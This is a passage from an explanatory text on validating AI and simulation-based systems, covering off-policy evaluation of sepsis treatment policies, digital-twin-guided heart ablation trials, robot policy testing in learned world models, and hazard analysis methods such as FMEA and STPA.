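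Boyer and colleagues' test can use more information than the model it evaluates. A bedside tool might use only age and blood pressure, for example, while the analyst uses dozens of other measurements to correct for confounding. The estimate of the tool's accuracy can be valid even if the tool is a poor model. Weighting alone may work better when we know a lot about how doctors choose treatments or when the outcome is very rare. Modelling the error may work better when we understand what causes the outcome.

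### The AI Clinician

Intensive care involves a series of decisions, so evaluating a new policy requires weights for whole sequences of treatment. Estimating how a new policy would perform from data collected under a different one is called off-policy evaluation. In its basic form, each patient's weight is

w = product over all steps of [ chance of the action under the new policy / chance of the action under the doctors' policy ].

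The estimated value of the new policy is the weighted average of the patients' results. Dividing by the sum of the weights, called weighted importance sampling, makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased.

The best-known medical use of this method is the AI Clinician, a program for treating sepsis that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018). They selected 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, the collection of Boston records that Cornish and colleagues later used to test Pulse. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, described each step with 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results, and used a clustering program to sort the steps into 750 states. The actions were the 25 combinations of five dose levels for intravenous fluid and five for vasopressors.

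The researchers used the records to estimate how often each dose combination led from one patient state to another, and eventually to survival or death. The program then computed which doses should lead to survival most often. This is a simple form of simulation that uses a table of probabilities instead of equations describing the body.

Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling to estimate that the program's policy had a higher value than the doctors'. They also tested the policy on 79,073 admissions in a second dataset from many American hospitals. Mortality there was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the program's recommendations.

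Agreement of this kind is weak evidence unless the analyst corrects for confounding. In the 1,000-patient example, a rule that nobody should get the drug would pass this test, because mortality was lower among the untreated patients. Yet following the rule would increase total deaths from 300 to 350.

Off-policy evaluation corrects for recorded differences between patients, but over many steps it may rely on very few of them. If a policy recommends exactly one dose at each step, a patient gets a nonzero weight only if doctors gave the recommended dose every time. Suppose doctors choose that dose 70% of the time. Over three days, or 18 steps, the chance that they choose it every time is 0.7¹⁸, or about 0.16%. Only five or six of 3,400 test patients would then count.

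Taufiq describes ways to limit extreme weights, such as capping them, but these methods introduce bias. The doubly robust estimator uses the same weights, so it remains unstable when the policies differ greatly. Taufiq also notes that most estimators estimate only the average outcome, which can look good even if a policy leads to very bad results for some patients.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues made similar criticisms in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019). In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning used for the AI Clinician, a program learns which actions lead to the most reward. They advised readers of reinforcement learning studies to check whether the program had all the information that influenced doctors' decisions, how many records are relevant to the new policy, and whether the program would behave as intended with future patients. Jeter,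 Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients instead of its average performance, and questioned whether it had learned the best treatment.

Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team co-wrote the 2019 guidelines, so they accepted that such studies need these checks. The team also replied to the discussion with a more detailed account of its methods, which can clear up misunderstandings about how the program works but cannot show that the hospital records contain everything that influenced the doctors. The AI Clinician later became the subject of a safety case, but the original results remain retrospective.

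### Vasopressin and the OVISS study

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS, is a more recent study of sepsis treatment that included several checks for hidden confounding. Its program made a much narrower decision than the AI Clinician did. Patients in septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and the program decided each hour whether to add a second one, vasopressin. It learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, with a reward that combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose.

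Kalimouttou and colleagues then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, typically 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 when doctors started it. Off-policy evaluation favoured the rule overall, but the estimate for the 628 patients set aside from the California hospitals was too uncertain to show a difference.

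In a separate analysis that weighted patients by their chance of receiving each treatment, care that matched the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The E-value measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain such a result away. If R is the risk ratio, inverted if necessary so that it is above 1, then

E = R + √( R(R − 1) ).

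For a common outcome such as death from septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. An odds ratio of 0.81 gives a risk ratio of 0.9, so R = 1/0.9 = 1.11 and E = 1.46, the figure in the study. A hidden factor that made both matching care and survival 1.46 times as likely could explain the whole association. By the same formula, a hidden factor that made both about 1.27 times as likely would be enough to extend the confidence interval to include no effect.

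Factors this strong are plausible. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Both could affect patients' outcomes and how doctors treat them.

The result also lost statistical significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, weighted all parts of the reward equally, or gave slightly less weight to later rewards. Two checks designed to expose false associations did not reveal any, which is somewhat reassuring. But many patients for whom the rule recommends vasopressin did not get it. Even among the 2,362 who did, only 338 received it in the recommended hour, so there is little direct evidence about what would happen if doctors followed the rule exactly.

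Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, interprets the link between vasopressin and survival differently. Patients who started it at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels were more likely to die, but Rimawi attributes this to how sick they were at the time rather than to the exact timing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah notes that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

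### From silent running to randomised trials

Developers can test a program in stages, each of which exposes patients to its advice a little more:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on old records | Large errors, and the estimated value of a policy if the assumptions hold | Whether hidden confounding produced the result |
| Silent running: the program processes current patients' data, but staff do not see its advice | Late or missing data, absurd recommendations, and how often it disagrees with staff | Whether following the advice would help |
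| Supervised use: clinicians see the advice and decide whether to follow it | How often they follow or override it, and why | How the same patients would have done without it |
| Randomised trial of access to the program | The effect on treatment and patients' outcomes | Whether each prediction behind the advice is right |

Silent running tests the program under real working conditions at little risk to patients. It can reveal, for example, that a laboratory result listed in old records at the time of the blood sample reaches the live system two hours later. But doctors treat patients as before during silent running, so any accuracy score still describes predictions under their existing policy. As *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) explains, a model that would wrongly deny radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours could pass a prospective test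 of this kind.

Supervised use adds a safeguard but makes the results harder to interpret. If clinicians follow the advice mainly for patients who are already improving, patients whose care matched the advice will do better even if the advice is useless. If outcomes improve after a hospital adopts the program, the cause could be a new drug or better staffing introduced at the same time.

Randomising access removes these problems. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomised trials, which randomly assign groups of clinicians to work with or without the program. The results include the effects of clinicians ignoring advice or misunderstanding predictions, which a test of the program alone would miss. But such trials are slow and expensive, and they cannot directly validate the program's predictions for each treatment, because clinicians still choose treatments for their own reasons,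 whether or not they have the program.

Researchers can validate those predictions with an ordinary trial that randomises each patient's treatment. They can also use the trial's data to evaluate a new policy, by looking only at patients whose assigned treatment matches the policy's recommendation. Suppose a trial randomly assigned half of the severe patients and half of the mild patients in the drug example to receive the drug. To evaluate a policy of treating only severe patients, we would look at the 250 severe patients who got the drug, of whom 40% would die, and the 250 mild patients who did not, of whom 20% would die. The policy's death rate would be 30%, compared with 25% for treating everyone. This estimate needs no correction for confounding, but it assumes that clinicians would always follow the policy.

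### Heart models that guide ablation

Some patient-specific simulators have reached prospective trials. Ventricular tachycardia is a dangerously fast heartbeat that often arises when an electrical wave circles through scar tissue left by a heart attack. Doctors treat it by ablation, threading a catheter into the heart and burning the tissue responsible. Finding that tissue can take hours, and the arrhythmia often returns.

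Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built a simulator of each patient's heart from a contrast-enhanced MRI scan. AP's *To fix a patient’s irregular heartbeat, doctors first tested its digital ‘twin’* (2026) describes how they set off an arrhythmia in the simulated heart, destroyed the tissue that sustained it, and checked whether another arrhythmia formed. They repeated this until they had a set of targets for the real procedure. Cardiologists loaded the targets into the system that guides the catheter and burned only those areas.

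The trial, TWIN-VT, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2026. According to *Digital Twin-Guided Ablation for Ventricular Tachycardia* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration limited it to one hospital and ten participants. At the end of the procedure, doctors could not trigger the arrhythmia in any participant, and there were no complications around the time of the procedure. This directly tests the simulator's prediction that burning the chosen tissue would stop the arrhythmia, but not its predictions about the alternatives the researchers rejected.

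More than a year later, eight of the ten patients had had no arrhythmia, and the other two had each had a single brief episode while healing. Johns Hopkins University's *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial* counts all ten as successes and compares this with traditional ablation's long-term success rate of 60%. Eight patients had stopped taking anti-arrhythmia drugs, and the other two had reduced their doses.

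Counting the two brief episodes as recurrences lowers the result from ten successes out of ten to eight, which weakens the comparison considerably. If the true success rate were 60%, ten out of ten would occur by chance only 0.6% of the time, but eight or more would occur about 17% of the time. The trial also had no control group, and these ten patients may have differed from the patients the 60% figure came from. The study suggests that the method is feasible, but it can't show how much the simulations improved the results.

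In the American Heart Association's *Digital heart twin offers potential new tool for treating dangerous heart rhythms* (2025), a researcher named Waight described the steps heart models would need to go through. The first was to show that the places a model identifies matter more than other places in the heart. The next was a trial comparing standard care with ablation guided by the model from the start. TWIN-VT used the model from the start but did not compare it with standard care.

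InEurHeart, a European trial published in February 2026, randomly assigned 113 patients at 14 centres to conventional ablation or to ablation guided by a three-dimensional model made from a CT scan. According to IHU Liryc (2026), the French heart institute involved in the trial, the model reduced the average length of the procedure from 149 to 120 minutes. In the model group, 77% of patients went a year without recurrence, compared with 67% in the conventional group. Major complications were rare in both groups, at 1.8% and 3.5%.

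The difference in recurrence is uncertain. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 6 percentage points worse with the model to 26 points better. A company that grew out of the institute makes the technology, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

IHU Liryc calls the model a digital twin but describes it as a map of the scar tissue, with no simulated treatments. The trial therefore provides evidence for planning with detailed images, not for choosing among simulated ablations. A trial of the simulations would give both groups of doctors the same images but only one group the simulated results. The Johns Hopkins team hopes to run a larger study with other hospitals and, AP reports, has already begun a trial for a more common type of irregular heartbeat.

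## Validating robots and vehicles in simulated worlds

A robotics team can usually run trials that a hospital cannot, but each trial needs a robot and a person to reset the scene, and some would endanger the robot or people nearby. Developers therefore run many tests in a simulator and fewer real trials to check how far to trust the simulated results. Because the simulator replaces the world, not the policy under test, that policy may be an ordinary neural network that never simulates alternatives itself.

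### Robot policies inside a video generator

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind. They started with Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots handling objects. Given an image of a scene and a planned series of robot positions, the resulting world model generates a video of what follows.

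The policies were eight versions of Gemini Robotics On-Device, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot with two arms. Each simulated test had five steps:

1. Four cameras photograph a real scene, and the policy receives the images with an instruction, such as to put a snack bar in the pocket of a lunch bag.
2. The policy chooses the robot's movements for the next second.
3. Veo generates what all four cameras would show during those movements.
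4. The policy chooses its next movements from the generated images, and the cycle continues until the video is eight seconds long.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

The policy responds to generated images, so an early mistake in the video can lead to movements the robot would never make in reality.

The tests covered five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The researchers varied the object positions, the background and the wording of the instructions, some of which contained typing errors or were in another language. They then ran the same policies on real robots from the same starting scenes. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including those with the edited scenes described below.

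Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose roughly in line with the real ones but were too low. One likely reason is that Veo still doesn't simulate contact reliably, especially with small objects, so a video can contain errors even when the policy acts correctly. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

The next policy's rate could be overestimated, so an underestimate for one policy can't be relied on as a safety margin. The eight-second limit also excludes most household jobs. Choromanski and colleagues describe consistent video from several cameras over a minute or more as a future milestone.

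### What correlation and ranking leave out

Choromanski and colleagues compared the predicted and real success rates with two measures. The first is the Pearson correlation. For policies with real success rates xᵢ and predicted rates yᵢ, whose averages are x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ).

The value is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

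The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), concerns the order of the policies. For each policy, we look for others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and take the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. The MMRV is the average of these values over all n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |xᵢ − xⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0 ).

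A perfect ranking scores 0, and the penalty for ranking two policies in the wrong order grows with the difference in how good they are.

Suppose that we test three policies in two simulators:

| | Real success | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Policy 2 | 60% | 85% | 75% |
| Policy 3 | 40% | 75% | 85% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.13 |
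| Average error | | 25 points | 25 points |

Simulator A's predictions correlate perfectly with the real success rates and rank the policies correctly, but they are too high by 15, 25 and 35 percentage points. Each prediction is 55% plus half the real rate, and adding a constant or multiplying by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation. If a warehouse required a success rate of at least 70%, all three policies would pass in simulator A, although only the first meets the requirement in reality. Simulator A's average error is at least as large as that of simulator B, which ranks the policies in the wrong order.

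Whether simulator A is useful therefore depends on its context of use, meaning the specific question people use it to answer and the decision that depends on the answer. It would be excellent for choosing the best of several versions during development, but using it to decide whether the chosen version is ready for the warehouse would be dangerous.

### Edited scenes and predicted hazards

Developers also want to know how a policy will cope with scenes unlike those in its training data. Choromanski and colleagues used an image-editing program to alter photographs of real scenes, and a second version of Veo to produce matching views from the other three cameras. They made four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then recreated the scenes with real cloths, toys and objects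 and tested five of the policies in them.

Veo predicted that the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes would be affected least by the soft toys, more by the cloth and most by the unfamiliar object. The real trials gave nearly the same order, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. Both figures are based on only a few conditions, so they are less precise than they look. The predicted success rates were again too low. All the policies did badly when handling unfamiliar objects, which made it harder to tell them apart.

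The videos also helped explain failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot moved towards a banana instead. In many of the failures with unfamiliar objects, the policy likewise steered the arm towards something more familiar. A developer could respond by collecting training data with more varied objects.

The researchers used the same method to look for unsafe behaviour. They used a language model to help select scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as an instruction to pick up "the bottle" when one of several bottles is dangerous. They left out requests that a filter could reject without simulation, such as one to pour bleach on an electronic device.

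In one video, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors was lying on it, which could have broken the screen. The researchers recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

Choromanski and colleagues give examples of such hazards but no rates, so we do not know how many predicted hazards would fail to appear on a real robot, or how many real hazards Veo would miss. These rates matter more for ruling out hazards than for finding them. Reproducing a predicted hazard once with props confirms that it is real, but even a hundred videos without an accident do not confirm that the robot is safe, because Veo may be unable to depict the accident that would happen.

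### Predicting success and predicting harm

Some later studies report even closer agreement between simulated and real performance. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared a video world model with RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real robot trials. They ran eight policies in the world model for 30 seconds at a time, starting from the opening images of RoboArena trials, and produced 4,186 videos. The simulated scores and the leaderboard had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.970. The comparison took about 100 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

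A language model that can read images scored each video from 0 for failure to 5 for success. A video that broke down when the robot touched its target earned 3, and one in which the robot only came close to the target earned 2. This partial credit keeps some of the video generator's mistakes from counting fully against the policy. But it also means the score is not a success rate, so nobody could use it directly to decide whether a robot succeeds often enough.

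When Jeon and colleagues used the plain success rate instead of the 0-to-5 scale, the Pearson correlation fell to 0.901 and the Spearman correlation to 0.922. They compared the scoring methods on the same eight policies, so some of the scale's advantage may not carry over to other policies.

They also edited the opening images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an operating room, and the correlation with the leaderboard was still 0.970. The edited backgrounds hardly changed the simulated ranking. But the leaderboard's trials did not take place in mines or spacecraft, so this result does not show that the ranking would hold in a real mine.

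*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that its world model, HF-WM, is useful for evaluating policies. But a simulator that accurately predicts how well robots perform tasks may not accurately predict how often they cause harm, and a study that measured the two separately found a large difference.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 household tasks in a physics-based simulator, each with a safety rule that is separate from the goal. For example, a robot may have to take an object from a crowded table without knocking anything over, or close a jar before lifting it. A program checks the rule at every step. For each trained policy, between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke the rule, so a test that recorded only success would have missed these violations.

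Robots that do nothing can look safe on such a test. Policies without training on these tasks followed the rules in 78–83% of runs, mainly because they often touched none of the relevant objects. In the runs where they did touch one, they broke a rule 30–54% of the time.

Peng and colleagues then compared the simulator with a real robot arm, using three policies in matched scenes. This gave 12 combinations of policy and setting, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs for each:

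| Measure | Correlation between simulated and real rates |
|---|---|
| Completing the task | 0.91 |
| Completing the task without breaking a rule | 0.88 |
| Breaking a rule | 0.09 |

They conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is. Whether it predicts even the safer policy depends on how safety is measured. The simulator correctly ranked the policies by how often they completed the task safely, but that rate depends heavily on whether a policy can do the task at all. When the simulator ranked policies by how often they broke a rule, the order matched the real one in only two of six cases, so a developer can't rely on the simulated ranking to predict which robot will knock over fewer glasses.

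Simulators might still be able to predict violation rates despite the low correlation. With only 30 runs, a policy that breaks a rule 20% of the time could easily show a rate from about 6% to 34%, and this noise can hide a real relationship. The real scenes also only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones. Still, the study provides no support for using the simulated rates.

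The type of unsafe behaviour did carry over from the simulator to the real arm. In both, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer. As with Veo's videos of the hand and the laptop, the simulator helped identify a possible failure but could not predict how often it would happen.

### Why world models show failed grasps succeeding

Veo's predictions were too pessimistic, but learned simulators can also be too optimistic. Their training videos come mostly from successful demonstrations, in which the object almost always rises when the gripper closes and lifts. A model can predict these videos well without learning that the fingers must be around the object. If a policy misses the object by two centimetres, the model may still show the object rising. The test would count the miss as a success, and a robot that planned with the same model could choose a bad grasp.

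This is a problem of support, because the data contain few examples of failed grasps. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to fix it without recording more failures. They changed the gripper's final position in recorded movements, so that it might miss the object or touch it in the wrong place. Their world model then generated videos of the altered movements.

The researchers could not compare the generated videos with real footage, because nobody had filmed what would really have happened. But some errors are obvious without a comparison, such as an object that floats or follows a gripper that is not holding it. People labelled such defects in tens of thousands of videos from several world models. A second neural network learned to recognise them, and Li and colleagues used its scores to train the world model to produce fewer defects.

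For the test, they prepared 160 altered movements across 54 tasks. Three people inspected every video without knowing which model had made it, and the majority decided whether it contained a defect:

| World model | Object defects | Interaction defects |
|---|---|---|
| DreamTrue before the extra training | 31.88% | 48.12% |
| DreamTrue after the extra training | 3.12% | 6.25% |
| GE-Sim 2.0, the best rival | 3.75% | 7.50% |

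Object defects include things that vanish or change shape, and interaction defects include things that move without a plausible cause. DreamTrue's extra training reduced the number of videos with interaction defects from 77 to 10. GE-Sim 2.0, its closest rival, had 12, so the test does not establish that DreamTrue is better.

Tests on recorded movements, where real videos were available for comparison, barely showed the improvement. A standard measure of picture accuracy rose only from 22.66 to 23.06 decibels, and a combined quality score fell slightly. A team that ran only these tests would have judged the two models almost equally good, although one of them showed implausible interactions in nearly half of the altered cases.

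A video without visible defects can still be wrong. If a gripper catches the edge of a box, the box might tip over, slide away or stay gripped. A convincing video could show any of these outcomes, but interventional correctness requires each to appear as often as it would in reality. The human judges could reject impossible outcomes but could not tell whether the possible ones appeared at the right frequencies. Li and colleagues also warn that their method may reward a plausible but physically incorrect video when something blocks the camera's view.

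They made a more direct check of outcomes with 240 runs by four policies. In this check, the truth came from another simulator, RoboTwin 2.0, and not from real robots. According to RoboTwin, 96 runs succeeded and 144 failed. Li and colleagues gave the world models the movements from each run and asked people to judge whether the resulting videos showed success:

| | Ctrl-World, an earlier model | DreamTrue |
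|---|---|---|
| Failed runs shown as successes | 26 | 12 |
| Successful runs shown as failures | 13 | 11 |
| Overall success rate (40.0% in RoboTwin) | 45.4% | 40.4% |
| Average error for each policy, task and setting | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |

DreamTrue's overall success rate is almost exactly right, partly because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. It misclassified 23 runs, counting 12 failures as successes and 11 successes as failures. The first kind of mistake is worse in a safety test.

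The check was also easier than the Veo study because DreamTrue's training data included other runs from RoboTwin, and because the movements were fixed in advance, so an early error in the video could not affect the policy's later actions. The results show that DreamTrue can often reproduce the outcomes of another simulator. Trials on real robots would be needed to test whether it can predict their outcomes.

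Tu and colleagues used a similar method to train HF-WM. They altered the gripper's position, its timing, and whether it opened or closed, then rewarded videos that followed the altered movement and looked physically plausible. Their method also has no recordings of the real outcomes, so testing HF-WM on real failures would be just as valuable.

### Correcting simulated results with real trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes SureSim, a method that lets developers use a biased simulator by measuring its error with a few real trials and subtracting it. SureSim applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that researchers in other fields use to combine a small set of careful measurements with many easily produced predictions.

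The team first runs the policy in n real scenes and in a simulated copy of each one. It then runs N more simulations of other scenes. In the simplest version, the estimate of the policy's real average score is

(1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ) + (1/N) × Σ Sⱼ.

The first sum covers the paired trials, where Yᵢ is the real score and Sᵢ the simulated one. The second covers the additional simulations.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 36 of 60 real trials, or 60%, and in 45 of 60 simulated copies of those trials, or 75%. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 15 percentage points. If the robot succeeds in 78% of 600 more simulations, the corrected estimate of its real success rate is 78 − 15 = 63%.

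A confidence interval for this estimate must allow for chance in both parts. Running more simulations reduces the uncertainty in the second part but not in the correction, which comes from only 60 pairs, so even a million simulations would not make SureSim's interval extremely narrow. The interval is still valid if the simulator is poor, because the correction measures the error whatever its size, but the simulations then don't make the interval narrower.

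Simulation helps only if the differences Yᵢ − Sᵢ vary less than the real scores do. If the real and simulated scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, then

variance of (Y − S) = 2(1 − ρ) × variance of Y,

which is smaller than the variance of Y only if ρ is above 0.5. This correlation is between individual paired trials. RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 is between the average scores of whole policies, and averages can agree closely even if the simulator often gets individual trials wrong.

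Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a three-dimensional model of each object from a single photograph and used a physics engine for the simulations. The scores gave partial credit, for example for a successful grasp followed by a bad release. Each estimate used 60 paired trials and 90% confidence intervals:

| Policy | Correlation in paired trials | Benefit of more simulations |
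|---|---|---|
| Trained to put a tomato on a plate, tested on other objects | 0.72 | Interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, equivalent to saving over 25% of real trials |
| π0, a general-purpose policy, with four starting positions | 0.59 | Equivalent to saving over 20% of real trials |
| π0 with three of those starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows cover the same policy and simulator. The fourth starting position was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation, so including it raised the correlation between real and simulated scores. The simulator could not predict the smaller differences among the other positions. The correlation therefore depends on the set of tests as well as the simulator, and a developer can raise it by adding a few obviously easy or hard cases.

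The guarantee assumes that the real scenes are a random sample of the conditions the developer cares about, and that the additional simulated scenes come from the same range of conditions. Badithela and colleagues met this assumption only approximately, because many of their additional objects came from online collections and had no physical counterparts. Running real trials only in scenes where the robot was likely to do well would violate the assumption more seriously, and the correction would be wrong for the other scenes.

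In principle, a team could use the same method to estimate how often a robot breaks a safety rule. But if individual violations in simulation were as weakly related to real ones as the simulated and real rates were in Peng and colleagues' study, the simulations would add nothing to the estimate, and the team would have to rely on real trials.

### How much a clean record proves

For a serious failure, the best possible test result is that it never happened. Suppose a robot has a constant probability p of dropping an object in each independent trial. The chance that it completes n trials without a drop is

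(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the answer is approximately

p = 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if 300 independent trials produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. The rate might be far lower, but these trials can't establish that. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

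The small samples common in robotics therefore provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if a policy broke no rules in one of Peng and colleagues' sets of 30 real runs, it could still break a rule in one run out of ten on average.

The trials must be independent and resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. Lifting the same mug 300 times from the same position is closer to one test than to 300. If the robot fails with wet mugs, more trials with dry mugs won't reveal it. The developers also have to restart the count of trials after changing the policy, unless they can justify applying the old results to the new version.

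Simulation makes it easy to run as many trials as the arithmetic requires, but the limit then applies to failures in the simulator. If a world model shows objects rising after missed grasps, three million runs without a failure could mean only that the model can't depict a drop. To apply the limit to the real robot, a developer needs separate evidence that the simulator would show a failure where the real robot would fail. One way to get this evidence is to recreate the conditions of known real failures and count how many the simulator reproduces.

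### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

The rule of three is especially demanding for cars. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a company's automated cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. They would have to drive even farther if any fatal crash occurred. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to test automated cars in dangerous situations without waiting for those situations to arise on the road.

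One way to validate an automated car is to simulate how it would have handled crashes that have already happened. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The researchers worked for Waymo, which was running automated cars in that area. They replaced one of the human drivers in each reconstruction with Waymo's driving software and simulated what would have happened.

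When the software replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, it avoided the crash every time, partly because obeying speed limits and stopping at red lights removes the cause of many fatal crashes. Replacing the other driver, who had to respond to someone else's mistake, was a harder test. The software avoided 82% of these crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle struck the simulated car from behind.

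These are counterfactuals in the strict sense. The reconstruction is the abduction step, replacing the driver is the action step, and running the simulation is the prediction step. As with the pushed box, the answer depends on what we hold fixed. Scanlon and colleagues kept the other road users on their original paths, whatever the simulated car did.

This assumption is most reasonable when nobody has time to react, and less reasonable if the software slows down several seconds before the original collision. A driver turning across the car's path might notice the larger gap and speed up, or see the car braking and stop. The simulation could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Engineers could add a model of how people react, but they would have to validate that model as well.

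Testing the software only on crashes that people caused also limits the conclusion, because these tests can show which crashes it might have prevented but not which new ones it might cause. If an automated car sometimes brakes hard for a shadow, the driver behind may hit it, even though a human in its place would have continued safely. To estimate the net effect on safety, a company also has to simulate ordinary driving and monitor its cars on real roads.

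Waymo now uses learned simulation as well. In 2026, the company described the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. The Waymo model generates matching camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser light). Engineers can change the car's route, the positions of other road users or the weather. This lets them create dangerous scenes that the cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an animal on the road.

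The robot studies suggest how to check such a model, whatever weight regulators give to virtual tests. Engineers could reproduce a random sample of simulated manoeuvres on a closed track, with dummies in place of people, and compare the stopping distances and collisions with those in the simulation. They could also start the model a few seconds before real near misses and see whether it produces collisions and narrow escapes in realistic proportions. They can't run real trials of scenes such as a tornado, so they would have to argue from the parts they can test separately, including braking on wet roads and detecting objects in poor visibility.

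## How these systems fail, and the safeguards for each failure

Tests show how a system behaves in the situations its developers thought to try. Engineers therefore work out what could go wrong before they decide what to test and which safeguards to build. They look for hazards, which are states of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a gripper closing near someone's hand. They also look for failure modes, which are specific ways one part can go wrong, such as a camera freezing.

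### Two methods of looking for failures

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part of a system could fail, what would cause the failure and how it would affect the whole system. They usually rate each failure for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number.

*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* rates each possible failure of an AI system in a clinic on how often it would happen, how severe it would be and how hard it would be to detect. Each rating can be up to 10, and the three are multiplied together. A hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. A model that isn't robust scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest score in the analysis, largely because staff would be very unlikely to notice its wrong predictions. The ratings are judgements,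 and multiplying them can hide important differences. For example, a rare, fatal error rated 1 × 10 × 4 gets the same score of 40 as a frequent nuisance rated 10 × 2 × 2.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the losses to prevent and works down. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. They then consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe:

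- the controller does not give it when it is needed;
- the controller gives it when it is dangerous;
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the command stops too soon or continues too long.

For each unsafe command, the analysts work out how it could come about and write a requirement to prevent it.

Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that have not failed. Suppose a program calculates the right insulin rate for a patient on a feeding tube. A nurse stops the feed for a scan, as the hospital's rules require, but the pump keeps delivering insulin. The patient's glucose falls dangerously, even though the program, the nurse and the pump all worked as intended. Engineers who examine the parts one at a time can easily miss this hazard. Analysts using STPA would find it when they considered what happens if insulin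 continues for too long.

*Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* cites an American Association of Physicists in Medicine report that found radiotherapy errors came more often from workflow than from equipment or software. Systems-theoretic process analysis can also cover the actions of the person a machine serves. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* divides dressing into segments and lists user actions in each that could lead to a hazard.

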